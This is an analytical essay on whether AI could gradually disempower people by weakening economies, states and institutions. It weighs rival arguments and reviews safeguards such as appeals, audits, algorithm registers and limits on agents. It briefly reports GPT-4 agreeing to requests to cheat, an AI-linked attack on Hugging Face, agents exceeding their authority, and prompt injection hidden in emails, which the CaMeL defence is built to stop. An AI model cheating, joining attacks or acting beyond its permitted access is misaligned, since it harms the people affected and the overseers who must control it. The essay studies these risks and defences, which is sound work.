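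1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems working for them in two ways. They vote and choose what to buy, and the systems also need their labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces human labour and thought, people lose both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. These systems already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
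5. Drift in one system can worsen drift in the others, as when a rich industry pays for laws that make it richer.
6. If all of them drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

People might live well for much of this process. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a future to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them.

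### Why societies serve people

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. For more than a century, about 60% of GDP in the United States has gone to paying for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Businesses therefore earn most of their money by making things that workers want to buy. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and businesses might earn more by serving the owners of AI, or other AI systems.

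Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that neglects sick workers loses some of their future work and taxes. If AI did that work, the government would no longer face that loss, and people claiming benefits would have to rely on votes, laws and officials' consciences. A government could also replace police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, with machines built to obey.

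Culture has had a similar limit. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, because only people could spread it. AI systems could keep spreading an ideology after it had stopped doing people any good.

The closest historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which get much of their revenue from oil or similar sources and so have less need to tax their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite research finding that such states become less responsive to the public. Political scientists dispute how general this is. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined records going back to 1800 and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy in the 1970s, when governments took over revenue that had gone to foreign companies.

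Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government that stops depending on its taxpayers may keep listening to them. But Norway still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army. AI could remove that need too, and there is no historical example of what would happen next.

### How losses could reinforce each other

People might use one system to repair another. If AI took most jobs, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would move the problem from the economy to the government. Citizens would depend on the government for income instead of funding it through their taxes, so they would lose leverage over it while it gained leverage over them.

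A small model shows what the feedback argument needs. Suppose people lose *a* points of political influence for each point of economic influence they lose, and *b* points of economic influence for each point of political influence. An initial economic loss of *d* then grows to

d / (1 − ab).

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, a loss of 10 points becomes about 13. If both are 0.9, it becomes about 53. If *ab* reaches 1, the losses continue until no influence is left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that *a* and *b* are above zero, but do not estimate either.

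Feedback also doesn't make a loss permanent. As long as *ab* is below 1, people who regain the original 10 points regain the rest as well. The loss lasts only if something stops them from regaining those 10 points.

### A case against the AI of today

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. They use "institution" for a field's shared norms and values, and "organisation" for the bodies that put them into practice. On this definition, a court could keep its judges and building while the institution of law decayed.

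They argue that AI does harm in three ways when people use it as its makers designed it:

- **It erodes expertise.** Staff hand over tasks because the output looks reliable, and so lose practice. Newcomers no longer learn the job from the people they replace.
- **It short-circuits decisions.** Software hides the rules it applies and removes the points at which somebody might object. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who refused to pass on a computer's false warning of an American missile attack.
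- **It isolates people.** Someone who works mainly with an agreeable chatbot gets less practice in handling colleagues who disagree. In a survey that they cite, 42% of workers who had received shoddy AI-made work from a colleague saw that colleague as less trustworthy.

The two arguments reach similarly grim conclusions for different reasons.

| | Kulveit and colleagues | Hartzog and Silbey |
|---|---|---|
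| Main cause | AI replaces the people whom societies used to need | Everyday use weakens skill, debate and relationships |
| When it starts | As AI takes over more work | As soon as an institution deploys AI |
| What AI must be able to do | Compete with people at most work | Seem good enough to rely on |
| Role of misaligned AI | Unnecessary, because competition is enough | Unnecessary, because the design is enough |

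Neither work gives a date. Kulveit and colleagues quote one researcher, Andrew Critch, whose personal estimate in 2024 was a 50% chance that people would gradually hand control to AI in a way that led to extinction, most probably in the 2030s.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "aligned" to societies as well as machines. A society could be misaligned, in their sense, even if every AI system in it did what its designers intended. Hartzog and Silbey's article leads to a similar conclusion through a different argument. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, summarises their claim as being that AI erodes institutions mostly while "working exactly as intended".

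The arguments are also in tension. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI can only draw on the past and cannot take intellectual risks. If so, organisations that keep skilled people should do better than those that replace them, and the competitive pressure to replace people that Kulveit and colleagues fear would be weaker. But claimants cannot leave a benefits agency for a competitor, so the agency can adopt a worse system because it is cheap, as Australia did with Robodebt.

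### Does using AI wear institutions down?

The claim about expertise has some support from hospitals. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

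Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI systems have no reason to challenge a decision is harder to judge. In the die-roll experiments, GPT-4 obeyed requests to cheat far more often than people did, which supports the claim. But at least one OpenAI agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, and hundreds of human officials kept Robodebt going. AI may make dissent rarer without eliminating it, and how much rarer depends largely on how often the people it replaces would have spoken up.

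The evidence for isolation is the weakest. The survey about shoddy work measured irritation with a colleague, which a badly written memo could cause even without AI.

In an abstract quoted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work. A tenant facing eviction may have to choose between a flawed chatbot and no help at all. Perlman disclosed that Claude helped draft his response, and his law school is keen on AI, but the objection is a good one. Hartzog and Silbey do acknowledge that institutions were already fragile.

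Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, thinks Perlman's objection somewhat misses the point. Perlman wants to weigh harms against benefits, while Horwitz reads Hartzog and Silbey as arguing for precaution against an irreversible catastrophe. Precaution makes sense if the harm would be irreversible, but their article gives much more reason to expect decay than to think an institution could not recover after it stopped using AI.

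Horwitz argues that respect for institutional roles was collapsing before language models arrived, and compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house that is already burning. If he is right, removing the AI would slow the collapse but not stop it.

In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus praises Hartzog and Silbey's paper but says its critique applies to current generative AI, not to every approach that somebody might invent. Hartzog and Silbey also include facial recognition and automated decision systems, which makes their claim broader than his but harder to defend. A single rule for all these systems has to cover both a chatbot that invents case law and the cost-predicting health algorithm, whose consistent records helped researchers expose its bias.

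### Will institutions have time to adapt?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think both arguments expect too much change too soon. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) compares AI with electricity. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Laboratories may improve AI quickly, but hospitals, courts and ministries change more slowly because they are limited by training, budgets and law.

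"AI as Normal Technology" cites a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. It also argues that competition doesn't always reward recklessness, since Waymo outlasted less cautious self-driving car rivals such as Uber and Cruise.

This view fits the Bank of England's finding that financial firms were still keeping advanced AI away from core trading in March 2026. It fits use by individuals less well, because a football match invented by a chatbot entered West Midlands Police's intelligence without the force needing to redesign anything. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues similarly argue that AI can damage institutions without fully automating human labour, because it already changes how hard it is to take part in public life and to oversee decisions.

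Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process, so slow adoption does not refute them either. Slow adoption gives people more time to respond, but the two sides disagree about whether people would use that time well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control and to create many new jobs supervising AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to firms that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor still worry about inequality, concentrated power and the decline of democracy, and argue that such risks deserve more attention if AI is a normal technology.

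Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, raised a different objection in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He doubted the scenario was plausible if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its designers intended. He argued that people with trustworthy AI advisers could ask whether they were losing influence and what to do about it, and that those who owned shares in AI companies would keep an income and some control.

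Kulveit and colleagues partly answer Greenblatt's objection. An AI system that is faithful to its designers may still work against everyone else. Ownership may not protect people for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. But their proposals include AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully, so they accept that good advisers would help. Greenblatt's objection is strong only if ordinary people, and not just companies and governments, get such advisers early.

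### Can AI strengthen institutions?

Researchers have also built AI tools to help people reach decisions together. The best-known experiments used the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and co-authors described it in *Science* in October 2024, after testing it with 5,734 people in Britain.

Groups of about five people considered a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The system then worked in stages:

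1. Each person wrote down an opinion.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system used those predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. People rated the winning drafts and criticised the best one.
5. The system used their criticisms to write a revised statement.

In one experiment, a randomly chosen participant in each group also wrote statements, and the others preferred the machine's version 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points over the whole process. Tessler and co-authors got similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. This replication is useful, but the system's developers ran it.

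The 56% shows that the machine wrote better than an untrained volunteer, but a professional mediator might have beaten it. The system also does not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. Because participants communicated through the machine and not with each other, the experiment cannot resolve Hartzog and Silbey's worry about isolation. A tool might find common ground for people without giving them practice in finding it themselves.

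Polis, an open-source platform, uses simpler statistics and has been used more in real politics. People submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Nobody can reply, so people can't quarrel on the platform. The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements with support in every group.

In 2015, a Taiwanese civic project called vTaiwan used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. Supporters of Uber and of traditional taxis voted differently on many points but agreed on others, such as safety. The government later drew on the results when it wrote new rules, though it was free to ignore them, as with every vTaiwan consultation.

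A decade later, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted about 4,000 statements on the region's future and cast more than a million votes. Google's Jigsaw unit used language models to summarise the results. The turnout was impressive for a local consultation, but participants chose to take part, and nobody ran a comparable consultation without the software. The figures show that the platform can collect and sort many opinions, but not whether local government became more responsive.

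Polis has even given the public some say over an AI model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used it to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. A small model that Anthropic trained on the resulting rules showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules, and did about as well on language and mathematics tests. Anthropic ran the exercise by choice and could have discarded the answers.

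These projects show that AI does not have to weaken every institution that uses it. They are weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment, because in each case somebody with power had decided to listen. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work could consult them carefully and still ignore what they said.

### How to recognise permanent damage

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a strict test: handing decisions to AI becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic means of restoring their influence. A long contract or a costly retraining programme would not meet this test, because contracts end and people can learn.

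Hartzog and Silbey write that an institution acquires "a half-life" when it deploys AI. To take that literally, suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 caseworkers who can decide claims by hand, stops training new ones, and loses 12% of them a year. Half would be gone after about five and a half years, and 78 would remain after 20. If each of those 78 trained two recruits a year and nobody else left, the agency would have more than 1,000 caseworkers again six years later. Even a severe loss of skill is reversible as long as a few experts remain and somebody can order and pay for the training.

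The power to order repairs therefore matters more than the amount of damage. The following observations would help to distinguish the two conditions:

| What to check | Reversible damage | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Working without the AI | The agency is slow and makes mistakes, but it copes | Nobody knows how to do the work, and no usable records exist |
| Response to a known fault | Officials eventually change or remove the system | Officials admit the fault but cannot change the system |
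| Effect of public pressure | A lost election or court case changes what the agency does | Elections and judgments continue but change nothing |
| Dependence on people | The state still needs residents' taxes and work | The state can pay for and defend itself without them |

One answer in the last column would not prove lock-in, since a government could fail to fix a fault through ordinary incompetence. Lock-in becomes more likely if several of these answers appear together and persist through a change of government. Robodebt falls in the middle column because officials defended it for years, but court cases helped to end it and the government repaid the money. The harm was still permanent for people who died, even though the institution could recover.

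The table cannot show how close a country is to lock-in. If lock-in comes suddenly, such as when the last independent experts retire or the state no longer needs human soldiers, the signs could stay in the middle column until shortly before it happens.

### Attempts to measure disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of laws. Each is a proxy. Laws can become more complex because society does, and a company might let AI make thousands of decisions that a manager could easily reverse. Wages could be especially misleading. Kulveit and colleagues present a simulation in which wages rise as AI spreads, then collapse before AI can do every task.

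*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates governments that rely on very advanced AI. In the simulation, they neglect slow-moving problems, lose the ability to judge for themselves, and pass the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a way to contest decisions. These figures follow from the equations Sahoo chose, and he did not test them against the record of any real institution.

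The largest measurement so far concerns individuals. In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and co-authors, two of whom had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, published an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They used an AI model to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. It classified the risk as severe for beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for value judgments in one in 2,100, and for actions in one in 6,000.

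These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 in the first category alone. Users tended to rate the risky conversations higher than others, so a company that tracked satisfaction could miss the problem or make it worse. The researchers usually could not see what people did afterwards, and mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm.

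The study also leaves out the kind of influence that matters most to Kulveit and colleagues, which citizens have because their government needs their work and taxes. That need could disappear without any citizen having an unusual conversation with a chatbot.

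## Which safeguards work?

Governments and researchers have proposed many safeguards for finding and fixing faults in AI systems, but have tested few of them in practice. There is at least some evidence about how well five of them work: appeals, independent audits, public registers of algorithms, limits on AI agents, and buying from more than one supplier.

### Appeals

Contestability means that a person affected by a decision can, in practice, challenge it and have it corrected. Someone who loses a benefit needs a letter with the real reasons, enough time to respond, and a reviewer who can overturn the decision. An appeal can then correct their case and help the agency find where its software fails.

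Appeals work well for the people who make them, but few people do. In 2023, private insurers in the US Medicare programme refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to KFF, a health research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. Appeals changed about 306,000 refusals, while about 2.8 million went unchallenged. The figures cover decisions by people as well as software. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the unchallenged refusals may have been wrong less often. But when Michigan reviewed its fraud findings, most of the unappealed ones were wrong too.

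An agency can correct more wrong decisions if it uses each appeal to find other people affected by the same fault. Suppose a software fault causes 1,000 wrongful refusals and 5% of the people affected appeal. Treating each appeal separately, as Robodebt's managers did, would correct at most 50 decisions, while reopening every decision the fault affected could correct all 1,000.

The EU's data protection law generally bans software from making decisions with serious effects on its own. Where the law allows exceptions, people can usually ask for a human to step in. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily, which made it harder to evade the ban through token human approval. In 2025 the court heard the case of a woman who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that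 the company had to explain, in terms she could understand, how it had actually used her data.

Appealing a decision is harder when the agency used a language model, because the model's stated reasons may not match what produced its answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that appeals need a stable record of the information the agency relied on, the rule it applied and why the rule fitted the facts. A claimant can dispute such a record even if nobody can explain how the model reached its answer.

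### A court that stopped a secret system

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. It linked records on people's work, taxes, property, housing and benefits, and gave points for each sign of risk. If the total passed a threshold, the system produced a potential match, which an analyst checked before the government issued a report recommending an investigation. The government did not separately inform the people it had flagged.

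In February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI, a government system for detecting fraud, violated the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that a system like SyRI could be a suitable way to fight it. But the government had kept the risk indicators and the model secret. It assured the court that inspectors had validated the model, but gave the court no way to check this.

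The judges ruled against SyRI despite the analyst's check, because the method for making the final selection was also secret. Nor did an independent body fully review each project before it started. The judges found that the government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", which created a risk of bias, and that outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. They did not measure SyRI's error rate or find that it had discriminated against anyone.

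This reasoning could be useful against more complex AI. A court that cannot understand a model can still require the government to show that the model is fair, and stop its use if the government won't. Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued, notes that the government did not appeal and that several municipalities had already stopped using SyRI under pressure from the case.

The case also shows how slow this route is. The ruling came almost two years after the claimants sued in March 2018. The claimants were mainly campaign groups, along with two writers. Someone SyRI had flagged might never have known there was anything to challenge.

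Risk scoring continued elsewhere in the Dutch government after the ruling. DUO, the student finance agency, used a simpler algorithm until 2023 to choose which students to check for false claims about living away from home. The algorithm used students' age, type of education and distance from their parents' home, but not their migration background. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) discusses an audit that found it still selected students with a non-European background disproportionately often. The auditors could discover this because the national statistics office supplied data that DUO did not have. The government apologised and set aside €61 million to compensate students.

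### New York's experiment with compulsory audits

An audit can find discrimination that no applicant could detect from a single rejection. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that rely heavily on software to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test the software for racial and sex bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software.

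The auditor calculates an "impact ratio". If software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 without violating the law, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked at 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because each employer decides whether its software is covered. Two companies could use the same product, and only the one that gave the product's score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and found audits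 for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

Nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers also had a reason not to publish bad results, since doing so could invite a lawsuit.

The ratios can make the software look fairer than it is. Gerchick and colleagues show that missing information could hide violations. In the example above, suppose another 40 applicants left the question about their sex blank and the software rejected them all. If they were all women, the software advanced only 40 of 140 women, and the true ratio was 0.57.

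For software that gives each applicant a score, New York City's bias measure compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1, which indicates no disparity. But the 20 highest scorers could all be men, and an employer that interviewed only those 20 would interview no women.

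New York City did a poor job of checking the audits published under its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls about hiring software never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

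Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The missing audits make it impossible to measure whether the law had any effect on discrimination.

### What makes an audit change behaviour

Public audits have changed products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests showing that face-analysis software from three companies made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests later that year, all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by at least 17 percentage points. Two companies not covered by the first audit had error rates of 31% and 23% for this group. The comparison was not randomised, but it suggests naming the companies helped.

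The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own auditors. In a randomised experiment by Esther Duflo and co-authors, some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI audit is harder to recheck than a pollution reading, but an auditor who depends on an AI company for future work has the same reason to be lenient.

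### Registers

A public register lists the algorithms an agency uses and what they are for. It addresses the basic problem that people don't know software played any part in a decision. Registers depend on agencies reporting their own systems, but agencies often don't report them.

New York City publishes an annual list of its agencies' algorithms, but in 2026 the state comptroller found that the city still lacked a complete inventory and had no formal process for the public to raise concerns, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its March list contained a record number of tools. The city was due to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June, but by September it had announced little beyond funding for six posts. In Britain, the *Guardian* reported in November 2024 that no central government department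 had registered an AI system since registration became mandatory.

Even a register that lists every system may reveal too little about each one. SyRI appeared in Dutch legislation, so its existence was public. But a register entry with only its name and purpose would not have helped a flagged person learn why the system had flagged her. To be useful to her, the entry would have needed the risk indicators and the results of any tests.

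### Limits on agents

Limits on an AI agent's access reduce the damage it can do when it exceeds its authority. An agency can let the AI read a file but not change it, require approval for actions that are hard to undo, and keep records of the AI's actions where it can't alter them.

An agency can also cap how much an AI agent does. Suppose a faulty agent closes 10,000 files a day and staff take three days to notice. It will have closed 30,000 files, but with a cap of 50 a day it would have closed 150. The cap would slow down a reliable agent just as much, so the agency would have to raise it as evidence of reliability built up.

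In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and co-authors tested CaMeL, a system that protects agents from malicious instructions hidden in emails or documents. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. Another reads the documents but can't take actions, and ordinary software checks every action against fixed rules. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in a standard test with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. That is a modest drop in performance, but CaMeL would not stop a model that wrote a harmful plan within the rules.

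Asking staff to approve every action works less well, because they may start approving requests without reading them. Firm limits on what an AI can access can reduce the number of requests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining its coding agent to approved files and websites cut permission requests by 84% in internal use.

*Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) calls for people to record each agent's objectives and lead the audits themselves. It warns that using AI to monitor AI leaves people with less control. But agents can produce far more records than people can read, and METR's investigators needed AI to get through the records from the Hugging Face attack. Fixed limits in ordinary software avoid part of this problem because people can inspect them beforehand.

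Limits on an agent's access fail when someone sets them up badly, as happened in several tests that reached outside organisations. They also can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs for its job.

### More than one supplier

Buying models from several suppliers is meant to prevent shared errors and dependence on one company. It prevents fewer shared errors than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and co-authors compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

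Suppose a benefits agency uses two models to approve or refuse claims. Each is wrong with probability p, and their errors have correlation r. The chance that both are wrong about the same claim is

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

If two models are each wrong about 10% of claims and their errors are independent, both are wrong about 1% of claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong about 5.5%. Staff who reviewed only the disagreements would then check nine claims in every hundred and miss more than half of the first model's errors.

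Diversity protects better against an outage or a supplier that changes its terms. To switch, an agency needs its own data, test cases and staff who can compare models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see open models, which a government can run and adapt itself, as a partial answer. They point out that a few firms still control the chip supply, officials tend to choose products with support and contractual guarantees, and someone must still decide which values an adapted model should have.

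### What the law requires

The EU AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It requires developers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, law enforcement and decisions about public benefits.

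These rules would help a reviewer who lacks the power to overrule the software. But they don't require reviewers to catch a minimum share of its errors, so an agency could comply and still have ineffective review. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* calls the Act's high-risk obligations "predominantly self-regulatory".

In July, the EU also postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the delayed duties. According to the law firm CMS, technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

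| Measure | Legally binding? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans on certain AI practices | Yes | Applied since February 2025, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Applied since August 2025 |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Yes | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Yes | Start on 2 August 2028 |
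| New York City's hiring audits | Yes | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California's law on the most advanced models | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decisions by businesses | Yes | Businesses must comply from January 2027 |
| White House accord | No | Signed on 29 September 2026 |
| AI companies' pledges to host evaluators | No | Made in September 2026 |

California's law on advanced models, SB 53, makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, but it doesn't require an independent audit. It defines those incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal might not count. The state's rules on automated decisions, which don't cover government agencies, will let people opt out of software that makes important decisions about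 them, unless the business lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring. Illinois also has an AI audit law, and New York's experience suggests that the law's value will depend on who decides which systems it covers and whether officials check the auditors' work.

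The White House accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the accord will repeat the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

Earlier in September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Evaluators who stay for months could learn much more than METR's team did in six days at OpenAI. But because the pledges are voluntary, either company can limit what the evaluators see or end the arrangement.

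### What safeguards cost

Safeguards can delay software that would have helped people. Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 5% wrong, and new software would get 2% wrong. A six-month audit before launch would then lead to 1,500 extra errors. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the software has a hidden fault that would cause 20,000 wrongful refusals before anyone fixed it, and the audit has a 50% chance of finding the fault. The audit then prevents 1,000 wrongful refusals on average, fewer than the errors the delay causes. If the chance of a hidden fault is 20%, the audit prevents 2,000 on average, more than the errors the delay causes. The agency could reduce both risks by trying the software on a small share of claims during the audit.

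Rules can also discourage useful tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York employers avoided using hiring software because of the audit law. Whether this helped applicants depends on whether the managers who replaced the software were fairer than it was. Nobody can make that comparison, because the law does not require employers to audit their managers.

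A weak audit may be worse than none if people believe it. Gerchick and colleagues recount that when New York City's law took effect, some news reports said it made companies prove their hiring software was free of racial and sex bias. The law required only a calculation, which could miss serious bias. An applicant who saw that a company had passed its audit might reasonably decide not to complain, and the city relied on complaints to find companies that broke the law.
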